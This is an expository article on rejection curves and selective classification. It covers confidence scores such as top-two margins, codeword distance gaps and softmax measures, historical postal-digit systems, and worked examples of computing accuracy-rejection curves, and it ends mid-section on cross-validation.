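# Rejection curves: testing whether a classifier's confidence scores track its accuracy

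## Classifiers that can decline a case

A rejection curve is a graph of how a classifier's accuracy on the remaining cases changes as its least confident answers are removed. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a handwritten digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. Most classifiers also produce numbers that can be used to compute a confidence score, which measures how far the answer stands out from the alternatives. People often accept an answer when its score is high and check it when the score is low, and a rejection curve tests whether this practice is sound.

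Postal sorting is the classic example. A machine takes an image of an envelope, splits the postal code into digits and computes ten outputs for each digit, one per numeral. It picks the numeral with the highest output. For a neat 7, the output for "7" might be 0.95, with nothing else above 0.02. For a scrawl, "1" might get 0.48 and "7" might get 0.45. The machine gives an answer both times, and the answers alone don't show which is less certain. A *confidence score* is a number attached to each prediction, with higher values meaning greater certainty, so it should be higher for the neat 7 than for the scrawl. It could be the top output or its lead over the runner-up, and it need not be a probability. With such a score, the sorting office can let the machine route the envelopes it reads with high confidence and pass the others to a person. In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri used this example in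 *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* to explain what they called a "rejection curve".

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to decline a case, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input lies where two classes overlap, or where the classifier has drawn the boundary between them badly. A novel input resembles nothing in the training data. Scores computed from a classifier's outputs mostly detect ambiguity, because many classifiers learn only the boundaries between classes, not which inputs are common. For example, a digit classifier given a letter B may well return an 8 with high confidence.

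### The terms, on a thousand envelopes

Suppose the machine reads 1,000 envelopes and gets 940 right, an accuracy of 94%. Each envelope has one score, such as that of its least certain digit. The office sets a *threshold*, the lowest score at which it accepts a reading, at 0.70, and 200 envelopes fall below it. The *rejection rate* is then 20% and the *coverage*, the fraction accepted, is 80%. Of the 800 accepted readings, 784 are correct, so the *selective accuracy* is 98% and the *selective risk*, its complement, is 2%. The human reader receives 44 of the machine's 60 misreadings, but must also read 156 envelopes that the machine had read correctly.

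El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write these quantities as averages over all the inputs a classifier could meet. They treat the system as a pair: a classifier $f$, and a selection function $g$ that equals 1 where the system accepts an input $X$ and 0 where it rejects it. (They also allow values in between, for systems that reject at random.) With a loss $\ell$ of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, coverage $\Phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

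$$\Phi(f,g) = E[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)},$$

where $Y$ is the true class. For the envelopes the numerator is 16/1,000, or 0.016, the coverage is 0.80, and the quotient is 0.02. A higher threshold shrinks both the numerator and the denominator. The risk falls only if the newly rejected envelopes contain a larger share of errors than the ones that stay.

Neither coverage nor selective accuracy means much by itself. For example, a mail-sorting machine can reach 100% accuracy by accepting only one clearly typed envelope, but it would be useless to the post office.

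People often confuse two properties of the scores. *Ranking quality* is how well the scores place correct predictions above wrong ones. One measure is how often a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 50%, and a useful digit reader might manage 90%. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of correct readings, so if 50 envelopes each have a score of 0.80, 40 should be right. If the office halves every score, the ranking doesn't change, but the calibration is ruined because envelopes marked 0.40 are right 80% of the time. If it gives all 1,000 envelopes a score of 0.94, the overall accuracy, calibration is perfect but the scores can't separate correct readings from wrong ones. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a good ranking is often enough for rejection.

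### Does higher confidence go with higher accuracy?

A classifier's confidence scores may not track its accuracy. *Confidence in classification*, by Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues, describes how this could happen. A classifier might be consistently right when its top probability is around 0.6 but sometimes wrong when it is around 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would then reject the reliable answers and keep the doubtful ones.

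Testing this requires cases with known answers. The evaluator sorts them by score, removes them starting with the lowest, and recomputes the accuracy of the rest at each step. The *rejection curve* plots this selective accuracy against the rejection rate. For the envelopes, it starts at 94% when the office rejects nothing and reaches 98% when the office rejects 20%. If the scores had been random numbers, rejection would have removed about the same fraction of right and wrong readings, and the curve would have stayed near 94%.

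Real scores can fail in this way. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) compared two scores for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. The usual score is a case's distance from the boundary. The alternative came from retraining the classifier with the case forced into the opposite class and measuring how much worse it fitted the training data. On a standard set of diabetes records, averaged over 500 random splits, the distance score never brought the error below 8%, however many cases were rejected, while the alternative brought it steadily down to zero. The alternative did better on five of six medical data sets, and on the sixth the two were indistinguishable. A poor curve therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is poor, since another score may rank the same cases much better.

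### From Chow to the risk-coverage curve

VisionBib's bibliography page *General Character Recognition Issues* lists Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, as the first appearance of rejection in classification. The paper treats reading characters spoiled by poor printing or equipment noise as a statistical decision. The system can be designed either to minimise the expected loss, after assigning a loss to each outcome, or to make the fewest errors at a fixed rejection rate. Chow (1970), *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, then gave an optimal rule, which declines a case when its highest class probability is below a threshold, and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The literature review in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) still dates the field from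 Chow's work.

Chow's results assume that the probabilities are known exactly. Under the best trade-off achievable with those probabilities, accepting more cases means accepting more risk. A trained classifier only estimates the probabilities, sometimes badly, so its curve isn't guaranteed to have this shape and has to be measured.

Reports on the neural networks that read US postal codes at the end of the 1980s included such measurements, though only at single points. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988) described a system that rejected a small percentage of digits as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. A year later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues tested a network on 2,707 digits, most of them from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post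 office, and it misread 3.4%. They argued that a user cares less about this error rate than about how many digits the network must reject to reach a given accuracy. To bring the error rate down to 1%, it had to reject 5.7% of the full test set, or 9% when tested on the handwritten digits alone.

Those percentages imply about 92 misreadings before rejection and 154 rejected digits, of which roughly 65 were misreadings. The network had therefore read more than half of the rejected digits correctly. The result also somewhat overstates the network's performance, because Le Cun and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same digits they reported on. About a quarter of the errors came from wrong labels in the test set, so the network may have read those digits correctly.

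Whole curves soon followed in Geist and Wilkinson's *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (1992), which analysed a competition with more than 40 character-reading systems and a test of 58,646 digits. Entrants could submit either a list of rejected images, which gives one point on the curve, or a confidence number for every image. The order of those numbers is enough to draw the whole curve. The paper compared the results with two extremes: perfect rejection, which removes only misreadings until none are left, and random rejection, which leaves the error rate unchanged. Of 38 systems, 34 fell between these extremes and had similar curves. Their error rates fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because as the misreadings ran out, the next rejected digit was less likely to be one.

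One of the exceptions had rejections that looked unusually efficient, but for 90% of the digits it rejected, the entrant had deliberately submitted an illegal character as the answer. These answers were easy to reject because they were sure to be wrong. Submitting them improved the rejection process by making the classifier worse, so a steep curve should be considered alongside the error rate before any rejections, where the curve starts.

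Geist also read 10,000 of the digits by eye. After setting aside 1.22% as ambiguous, he misread 0.35% of the others, while the best machine at the same rejection rate made more than four times as many errors. This result comes from one reader on one test, but it suggested that the machines of 1992 could be made much more accurate.

In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri used the plot for a new purpose, judging confidence scores, while comparing ways to train classifiers with many classes on tasks such as pronouncing English words. They wrote that a smooth rise shows the scores can be converted into accurate probabilities, while a flat or falling stretch means the scores are unrelated to performance or inversely related to it. The claim about probabilities is a strong one for a plot that uses only the order of the scores.

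Others arrived at the same idea for practical reasons. According to Krzanowski and colleagues, Battiti and Colla argued in 1994 that a fair comparison of classifiers needs their accuracies over a range of rejection rates. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) proposed such curves for classifiers of gene-activity data in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*. They argued that in healthcare it is safer to leave a sample unclassified than to classify it with low confidence.

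El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced most of the subject's present vocabulary in 2010, including "selective classification" and the "risk-coverage" trade-off. They studied which combinations of risk and coverage any learning method could achieve. In the simplest setting, the labels contain no noise and the correct rule is one of a finite list of candidates. A classifier can then accept only the inputs on which all candidates that fit the training data agree. It never errs on the inputs it accepts, and the share it must reject shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, a classifier with zero risk may have to reject everything, which happens for some distributions even when the candidates are straight-line boundaries. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to modern networks,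 using the risk-coverage curve as the full profile of a classifier's performance.

### One plot, many names

In a footnote to their 2011 paper, El-Yaniv and Wiener call the accuracy-rejection curve an equivalent variant of the risk-coverage curve. Subtracting each coordinate from 100% converts one curve into the other, so the envelope machine's point at 20% rejection and 98% accuracy becomes a point at 80% coverage and 2% risk. Other fields have different names for this plot or similar ones.

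| Name | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | With a useful score, the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection curve, accuracy-rejection curve | Rejection rate | Selective accuracy | rises |
| Risk-coverage curve | Coverage | Selective risk | rises, since more coverage brings more risk |
| Error-reject curve | Rejection rate | Error rate | falls |
| Prediction-rejection curve | Rejection rate | Error, or a quality score | falls for error, rises for quality |
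| Retention curve | Share of cases kept | Error, or a quality score | rises for error, falls for quality |
| Referral curve, mostly in medicine | Share of cases sent to an expert | Accuracy on the others | rises |

Some retention and prediction-rejection curves treat every rejected case as one that a person has corrected, and divide the remaining errors by all cases. At 20% rejection, the envelope machine then has an error of 1.6% instead of 2%. Even random scores give a falling line on such a plot, because every rejected case counts as correct. The vertical axis may also show a measure other than accuracy, such as the squared error of a numerical forecast. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses *calibration-coverage* curves, which look similar but show how well stated probabilities match frequencies among the accepted cases. A classifier can do well on that measure while making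 many mistakes.

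## Confidence scores from the top-two margin and from codeword distances

A classifier's outputs can supply several confidence scores. One of the simplest is the *top-two margin*, the highest class output minus the second highest:

$$m = o_{(1)} - o_{(2)},$$

where $o_{(1)}$ and $o_{(2)}$ are the two largest outputs. The neat 7 of the postal example has a margin of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, and the scrawl has a margin of 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03. A small margin means a near tie, in which a slightly different image or training run could have changed the answer. The highest output alone can hide a tie. In many networks the outputs need not add up to one, so a digit can get 0.80 for "4" and 0.78 for "9". Its top output looks healthy, but its margin is only 0.02.

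### The margin on postal digits

Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories used near ties to reject digits in three successive systems that read US postal codes. Denker and colleagues measured confidence by comparing the most active output with the runner-up. They rejected uncertain digits because, although finding a rejected envelope's destination by other means is costly, sending the envelope to the wrong place costs far more. Their system misread about 6% of digits when it rejected none, and 1% of the remaining digits when it rejected 14%.

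That system relied on image features designed by hand. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that learned its features from the images instead. Its error was about 5% on 2,000 test digits, according to Harvey Mudd College's course slides, *Additional Applications of Backpropagation*. Rejecting the digits on which two or more outputs were about equal cut the error to about 1%, at a rejection rate of 12%. The third reader, from 1990, is the network of Le Cun and colleagues described earlier, a pruned version of the 1989 network. Its row in the table covers only handwritten digits.

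| Network | Error with no rejection | Rejected to reach 1% error | Share of rejected digits that were misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denker and colleagues, 1988 | about 6% | 14% | about 37% |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | about 5% | 12% | about 34% |
| Le Cun and colleagues, 1990 | 4.6% | 9% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Of 1,000 digits, for example, the 1988 system misread about 60 in all and about 9 of the 860 it accepted, so about 51 of the 140 rejected digits were misreadings. The share of rejected digits that were misreadings changed little from one network to the next. The rejection rate fell mainly because the later networks made fewer errors, not because near ties became a better sign of error. Small differences in the last column mean little, since the inputs are rounded and the 1990 thresholds were tuned on the test digits.

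Le Cun and colleagues trained the correct output towards +1 and the other nine towards −1. Their 1990 rule accepted a digit only if the top output exceeded one threshold, the runner-up stayed below another, and the margin between them exceeded a third. The first two conditions catch cases that the margin misses. A smudge might produce a top output of −0.2 and a runner-up of −1, a comfortable margin of 0.8, although no output has responded strongly. But three thresholds don't rank the digits in a single order, so Le Cun and colleagues had to search for the combination that rejected the fewest digits at 1% error.

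A margin that is safe between one pair of classes may also be doubtful between another. Denker and leCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, plotted the 1990 network's outputs for pairs of digits. The 0s and 1s formed separate clusters with a few stragglers, so a small rejection region between them was enough. The 3s and 5s were much harder to separate. To address this, they estimated the probability of each class from how labelled digits scatter in output space, using a "calibration" set separate from the training and test digits.

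### Giving each class a codeword

The digit networks have one output per class. An *error-correcting output code* instead gives each class a string of bits, its codeword, and trains a separate two-way classifier for each bit position. Dietterich and Bakiri give a recipe that produces this seven-bit code for four classes:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | 1111111 |
| B | 0000111 |
| C | 0011001 |
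| D | 0101010 |

Each column defines one learning task. The classifier for the fifth bit, for example, learns to tell classes A and B from classes C and D. To classify a new case, the system collects the seven predicted bits and picks the class whose codeword is nearest to them.

The extra bits let the system tolerate some mistakes. Any two of these codewords differ in four positions, a *Hamming distance* of 4. If one classifier gets its bit wrong, the resulting string differs from the correct codeword in one position and from every other codeword in at least three, so the system still picks the right class. In general, a code with a minimum distance of $d$ can correct $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. Having one output per class is equivalent to using the codewords 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Any two of these differ in only two positions, so they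 can't correct any errors.

This works only if the classifiers make fairly independent mistakes. Two identical columns would produce the same mistakes, and so would two columns where one is the other with every bit reversed, because separating A and B from C and D is the same task as separating C and D from A and B. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore designed codes in which both the codewords and the columns were well separated. On their English pronunciation task, decision trees with such a code got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for a single tree covering all classes and 68.6% for one tree per class. They left open why the mistakes were independent enough, given that every classifier learned from the same examples with the same algorithm.

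### The codeword distance gap

Most bit classifiers give a probability that the bit is 1, not just a 0 or a 1. Dietterich and Bakiri keep these probabilities and measure how far they lie from each codeword by the $L^1$ distance, the sum of absolute differences. For outputs $b_1, \dots, b_n$ and a codeword $w$ with bits $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$L^1(b, w) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} |b_j - w_j|.$$

The classifier predicts the class whose codeword is nearest. Its confidence score, the *codeword distance gap*, is the distance to the second-nearest codeword minus the distance to the nearest.

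Suppose one case produces the outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8). Its distance from B, whose codeword is 0000111, is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4. Another case produces (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8). The same sum for every codeword gives:

| Case | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to D | Answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | B | 2.2 |
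| Doubtful | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | B | 0.2 |

The system answers B both times, but in the doubtful case C is almost as close.

The gap depends on fewer bits than the distances do. If $w$ is the nearest codeword and $v$ the second-nearest, then

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(|b_j - v_j| - |b_j - w_j|\big).$$

The two terms cancel where the codewords have the same bit, so only the bits on which the two nearest codewords differ contribute to the gap. The difference is $b_j - (1 - b_j) = 2b_j - 1$ where $w_j = 1$ and $v_j = 0$, and $1 - 2b_j$ where $w_j = 0$ and $v_j = 1$. B and C differ in bits 3 to 6, which contribute 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.2 in the clear case and −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 in the doubtful one.

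Each of these contributions lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed the Hamming distance between the two nearest codewords. Here that distance is 4, and the gap reaches it only if the case's outputs exactly match B's codeword on all four bits where the two codewords differ.

With one output per class, the codewords of any two classes differ only in the bits belonging to those classes. If the highest output is $o_{(1)}$ and the runner-up is $o_{(2)}$, the gap is

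$$(2o_{(1)} - 1) + (1 - 2o_{(2)}) = 2\,(o_{(1)} - o_{(2)}),$$

exactly twice the top-two margin. The scrawled digit, with a margin of 0.03, has a gap of 0.06. Because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged, the margin and the gap give such a classifier the same rejection curve.

The limit on the gap matters when codewords are unevenly spaced. A flawless reading has a gap equal to the distance from its codeword to the nearest other codeword. Dietterich and Bakiri also show a six-bit code for digits in which each bit stands for a feature such as a vertical line or a closed curve. In that code, a flawless 2 would have a gap of 2, but a flawless 4 would have a gap of only 1 because the codewords for 4 and 5 differ in a single bit. A threshold of 1.5 would reject every 4, however neatly written. The seven-bit code doesn't have this problem because its codewords are all equally far apart.

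### Rejecting the answer or single bits

A system built on codewords can also decline before it chooses a class, by rejecting individual uncertain bits. *A Framework for Multiclass Reject in ECOC Classification Systems* (Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella) compares this with rejecting the decoded answer.

Their rule for the decoded answer rounds the outputs to bits and rejects the case if the nearest codeword is too many bits away. Unlike the gap, this distance includes doubt on bits that don't separate the leading classes. The two scores also differ when the outputs aren't rounded. The outputs (0, 0, 0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.65, 1) are at a distance of 1.4 from B, the same as in the clear case above, but their gap is only 1.2 because all the doubt falls on the four bits that separate B from C. Rounding also leaves few possible scores. With the 14-bit code that Marrocco and colleagues used for one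 data set, the threshold has a useful range of only 0 to 7, so the curve has few points.

The rule for single bits erases any output that lies too close to 0.5. If $\nu$ of the remaining bits are wrong and $\mu$ bits have been erased, a code with minimum distance $d$ still gives the right class as long as

$$2\nu + \mu < d.$$

An erased bit thus does half as much damage as a wrong one. A code with a distance of 7 is sure to correct three wrong bits, but not four. If four bits are wrong, erasing two of them lowers the sum from 2 × 4 = 8 to 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, and the system recovers the right class. If it also erases two correct bits, the sum returns to 8. Erasing therefore helps only when more than half of the erased bits were wrong.

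To decode a string with erased bits, the system fills the erased positions with zeros and finds the nearest codeword, then does the same with ones. It keeps whichever of the two codewords fits the unerased bits better and rejects the case if they tie. Suppose it erases outputs within 0.15 of 0.5. The clear case loses only its sixth bit, and all the others match B. The doubtful case loses bits 3 to 6, which are the bits that separate B from C. The remaining bits, 0, 0 and 1, fit both classes equally well, so the system should reject it.

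Marrocco and colleagues tested both rules on four standard data sets, with 6 to 11 classes, and found them practically equivalent. Applying the single-bit rule first and then the decoded-answer rule gave fewer errors than either rule alone at almost every rejection rate, except on a set of spoken vowels, where rejecting only decoded answers did better up to a rejection rate of 18%. The comparison favours the combination somewhat, because it has two thresholds to adjust. They drew a curve for each setting of one threshold and compared the lower boundary of these curves with the single curve of each simpler rule. A later paper by Simeone, Marrocco and Tortorella, *Shaping the Error-Reject Curve of Error Correcting Output Coding Systems*, also used such curves to study rejection at different levels of the system.

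Rejecting single bits requires a different decoding procedure and bit classifiers with graded outputs. The codeword distance gap also needs graded outputs, but it gives uncertain bits less weight rather than erasing them. An output of exactly 0.5 adds nothing to the gap.

### What greater code distance can achieve

Coding theory guarantees the right class when few enough bits are wrong, but that guarantee doesn't cover how often trained classifiers meet this condition. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) answered this for one model of classifier errors in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*. In that model, each bit classifier's estimate is the true probability $p$ that its bit is 1, with Gaussian noise added to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The system picks the class whose codeword has the highest product of bit probabilities, instead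 of the smallest $L^1$ distance. As with the gap, the bits on which two codewords agree cancel, so only the bits on which they differ affect the comparison between their classes.

In one family of codes that Kumoi and colleagues examined, the most probable class's average lead over a rival grows in proportion to the distance between their codewords, which is the number of bits that differ. The random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the distance. Increasing the distance from 6 bits to 24 makes the lead four times as large but the variation only twice as large, so noise is much less likely to put the rival ahead.

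Kumoi and colleagues proved bounds on the *excess error*, the amount by which the system's error rate exceeds that of an ideal classifier that knows the true class probabilities. With $M$ classes, the excess is at most $M - 1$ times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the minimum distance grows, though for some codes the proof needs a further condition on the class probabilities. If the codewords of the two most probable classes stay within a fixed distance of each other, the excess can't fall below a certain positive level. Large distances are therefore sufficient and necessary for removing the excess error in this model.

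The result is also relevant to Dietterich and Bakiri's question about independent mistakes. Noise that shifts all the bit classifiers together does no harm, but noise attached to particular classes limits the benefit of moving codewords further apart. In one example, the effective distance levels off at 10 however far apart the codewords are, and no code can entirely remove the excess error caused by this kind of noise. In tests on image features from a standard neural network, the excess error similarly fell as the minimum distance grew, and on the tasks with more classes it levelled off at a moderate distance.

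These bounds concern how often the system picks the wrong class, not how well the gap ranks its answers. Even the ideal classifier makes errors when an image could be either a 1 or a 7, and no code can prevent them. We would want such images to have small gaps, so that a threshold could reject them.

### Softmax, entropy and ensemble scores

Many modern classifiers turn their raw class outputs, called *logits*, into numbers that are positive and add up to one. The usual formula is the softmax,

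$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The results have the form of probabilities, but nothing in the formula makes them match actual frequencies. Several confidence scores start from these numbers. In the table, subscripts in brackets rank the classes from highest to lowest, and $v_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$ among $K$ separately trained classifiers, an *ensemble*.

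| Score | Formula | Sign of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $p_{(1)}$ | high |
| Softmax margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | high |
| Logit margin | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \ln\big(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)}\big)$ | high |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | low |
| Ensemble disagreement | $1 - \max_i v_i / K$ | low |

Both margins are the top-two margin, computed from different outputs. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes and is highest when they are equal. Low entropy and low disagreement indicate confidence, so an evaluator reverses their signs before sorting.

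Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every $p_i$ unchanged, so the softmax discards the logits' overall level. A smudge that produces only weak outputs can therefore get as high a confidence score as a clear digit. Le Cun and colleagues kept information about the level by setting a separate threshold on the top output.

Ensemble disagreement measures whether the training data determine the answer, which a single network's outputs may not show. If seven of ten networks read a digit as 1, two read it as 7 and one reads it as 4, the disagreement is 0.3. Ten networks allow at most ten different scores, so many cases tie. Denker and leCun estimated a similar kind of uncertainty without training extra networks. They calculated which other settings of the network's weights would fit the training data about as well, and how much the outputs would vary across those settings.

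These scores often broadly agree, but they need not put cases in the same order. Here are three cases with three classes each:

| Case | Class probabilities | Maximum probability | Softmax margin | Logit margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Q | 0.45, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| R | 0.58, 0.38, 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

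From most to least confident, the cases rank R, P, Q by maximum probability; R, Q, P by softmax margin; Q, R, P by logit margin; and P, R, Q by entropy. A person with time to check only one case would check P if using either margin, because two of its classes are nearly tied. If using maximum probability or entropy, they would check Q, because its probability is spread over all three classes. Which score catches more errors depends on the kind of mistake the classifier makes.

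Even the scale of the logits can change the order. Doubling all the logits doubles every logit margin, so the order by logit margin stays the same. But it raises the maximum probability of Q to 0.57 and that of P only to 0.51, so P and Q swap places in the order by maximum probability. With only two classes, the four scores in this table always give the same order, because each then depends only on the larger probability.

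## Building the curve step by step

To draw a rejection curve, an evaluator needs a trained classifier, a rule for computing its confidence scores, and test cases that have known answers and played no part in training. The procedure is short:

1. Run the classifier on every test case and record its prediction and confidence score.
2. Mark each prediction as right or wrong.
3. Sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest.
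4. Plot the accuracy on all the cases at a rejection rate of zero.
5. Remove the lowest-scoring case, recompute the accuracy of the rest, and plot it against the share of cases removed so far. Repeat until one case remains.

Let $n$ be the number of cases, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th case in the sorted order is right and 0 if it is wrong. After $k$ rejections, the rejection rate is $k/n$ and the selective accuracy is

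$$A_k = \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} c_i.$$

Removing the last case too would leave zero correct answers out of zero, and papers treat the accuracy at this point differently. Nadeem and colleagues end every curve at 100%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets the accuracy to 0. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which compares confidence scores for an image classifier, leaves it undefined. Leaving it undefined is safest, because a line that always ends at 100% can make a falling curve seem to recover.

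### Ten cases

Suppose a classifier's answers on ten cases, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right.

| Rejected | Last case rejected | Right among accepted | Selective accuracy | Oracle | Accepted errors, as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | wrong | 7 of 9 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 20% |
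| 2 | right | 6 of 8 | 75% | 87.5% | 20% |
| 3 | wrong | 6 of 7 | 85.7% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | right | 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | wrong | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The accuracy stays at 100% for the remaining three points. If $m$ cases remain at accuracy $A$, rejecting a wrong answer raises the accuracy by $A/(m-1)$, and rejecting a right one lowers it by $(1-A)/(m-1)$, which is zero when every accepted answer is right. The first rejection therefore adds 7.8 percentage points and the sixth adds 20, although each removes one wrong answer. The decrease in $m$ is enough to make curves more jagged towards the right.

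Two reference lines, one for random rejection and one for perfect rejection, help interpret the result, as they did for Geist and Wilkinson. On average, random scores give a flat line at 70%. But one random ordering in six puts four right answers at the top, so reaching 100% after six rejections is weak evidence that these scores are any good.

The other line, the *oracle curve*, removes every wrong answer first and reaches 100% after three rejections. If $a$ is the accuracy with no rejection and $r$ is the rejection rate, the oracle's selective accuracy is

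$$A^{*}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a}{1-r}, & r < 1-a,\\[2mm] 1, & 1-a \le r < 1. \end{cases}$$

The oracle keeps the classifier's answers and improves only their order, so a more accurate classifier has a higher oracle curve. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the two curves the *selective-classification gap*. The gap is 14.3 points after three rejections. No real score can be expected to eliminate it, because some inputs are ambiguous.

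### Raising a threshold in fixed steps

Dietterich and Bakiri built their 1995 curves by raising a minimum confidence $\theta$ in fixed steps, rather than by removing cases one at a time. Starting at $\theta = 0$, they recorded the share of cases below $\theta$ and the accuracy on the rest at each step, until they had rejected every case.

Suppose the ten cases have scores of 0.04, 0.13, 0.18, 0.32, 0.45, 0.57, 0.83, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.98, and $\theta$ rises in steps of 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 rejects one case and 0.2 rejects three, so the curve misses the dip to 75% accuracy at two rejections. A threshold of 0.9 rejects seven cases. The next step rejects the remaining three, which leaves no cases for computing accuracy, so the curve ends at a rejection rate of 70%.

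A curve ends early when many cases lie within one step of the highest score, whether that score is high or low. Dietterich and Bakiri took an early end as a sign that the algorithm could classify very few cases confidently, but this doesn't follow from the procedure. Smaller steps lengthen the curve, unless the top cases are exactly tied. Nadeem and colleagues used 500 steps of 0.2% each.

Sorting the scores avoids having to choose a step size, but the resulting curve describes a batch. It shows what happens if the sorting office collects 1,000 envelopes and rejects the 200 with the lowest scores. A machine that handles envelopes one at a time needs a threshold set in advance, and the share it rejects will vary with the mail. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) therefore evaluates the two policies separately.

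### Tied scores

Sorting by score doesn't determine the order of tied cases, and some scores produce many ties. Suppose the four most confident of the ten cases keep their scores but the other six, three right and three wrong, all tie. After three rejections, the accepted cases are the top four plus three of the tied ones. If those three are right, the accuracy is 100%, but if they are wrong, it is 57.1%. A program that happens to list the right answers first would draw an oracle curve, even though the six tied scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

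The usual remedy is to average over all orderings of the tied cases. Suppose $b$ cases score above the tied group and contain $E_b$ errors, and the group has $m$ cases with $e$ errors. When the system accepts $j$ cases from the group, *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* gives the expected selective risk as

$$\frac{E_b + j\,e/m}{b+j}.$$

In the example, the average error rate is (0 + 3 × 3/6) / (4 + 3), or 21.4%, so the accuracy is 78.6%. Gogulapati and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) use the same average. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) approximates it with 50 random orderings, for a yes/no flag that divides 300 pieces of language-model reasoning into groups of 221 and 79. This flag has only one threshold between accepting everything and accepting nothing, at a coverage of 73.7%. The rest of its curve shows the expected result of choosing at random within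 a group.

In the tied example, joining real thresholds with a straight line overestimates the accuracy between them. The line from 70% at no rejection to 100% at six rejections passes through 85% at three, well above the correct 78.6%. The expected number of errors falls in a straight line, but the number of accepted cases shrinks too, so accuracy follows a curve below the line. Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, points out that this common way of drawing error-reject curves overestimates performance. The problem is negligible on a large test set with few ties, where neighbouring points are very close together.

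### Accepted cases or all cases

The last column of the ten-case table divides the accepted errors by all ten cases, as some retention curves do. The result is what Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the *generalized risk*. It and the selective risk estimate different probabilities:

$$\text{selective risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}), \qquad \text{generalized risk} = P(\text{wrong and accepted}).$$

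After five rejections, the selective risk is 20% and the generalized risk is 10%. A patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted would want to know the selective risk, while a hospital needs the generalized risk to estimate how many of its next 1,000 patients will receive an undetected wrong diagnosis.

The choice of measure changes the shape of the curve. Rejecting a right answer raises the selective risk if any errors remain, but does not change the generalized risk. In the table, the generalized risk never rises as rejections increase, so the three dips in accuracy do not appear in it. Traub and colleagues prefer the generalized risk for comparing methods across all thresholds, because at that stage nobody knows which cases the system will accept. Selective accuracy is a more direct check of whether the answers left at a particular threshold are reliable.

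### Pooled folds and reused data

When labelled cases are scarce, evaluators often use *cross-validation*. They split the cases into, say, five folds and, for each fold, train a classifier on the other four and test it on that fold. This produces five classifiers, whose scores may be on different scales.

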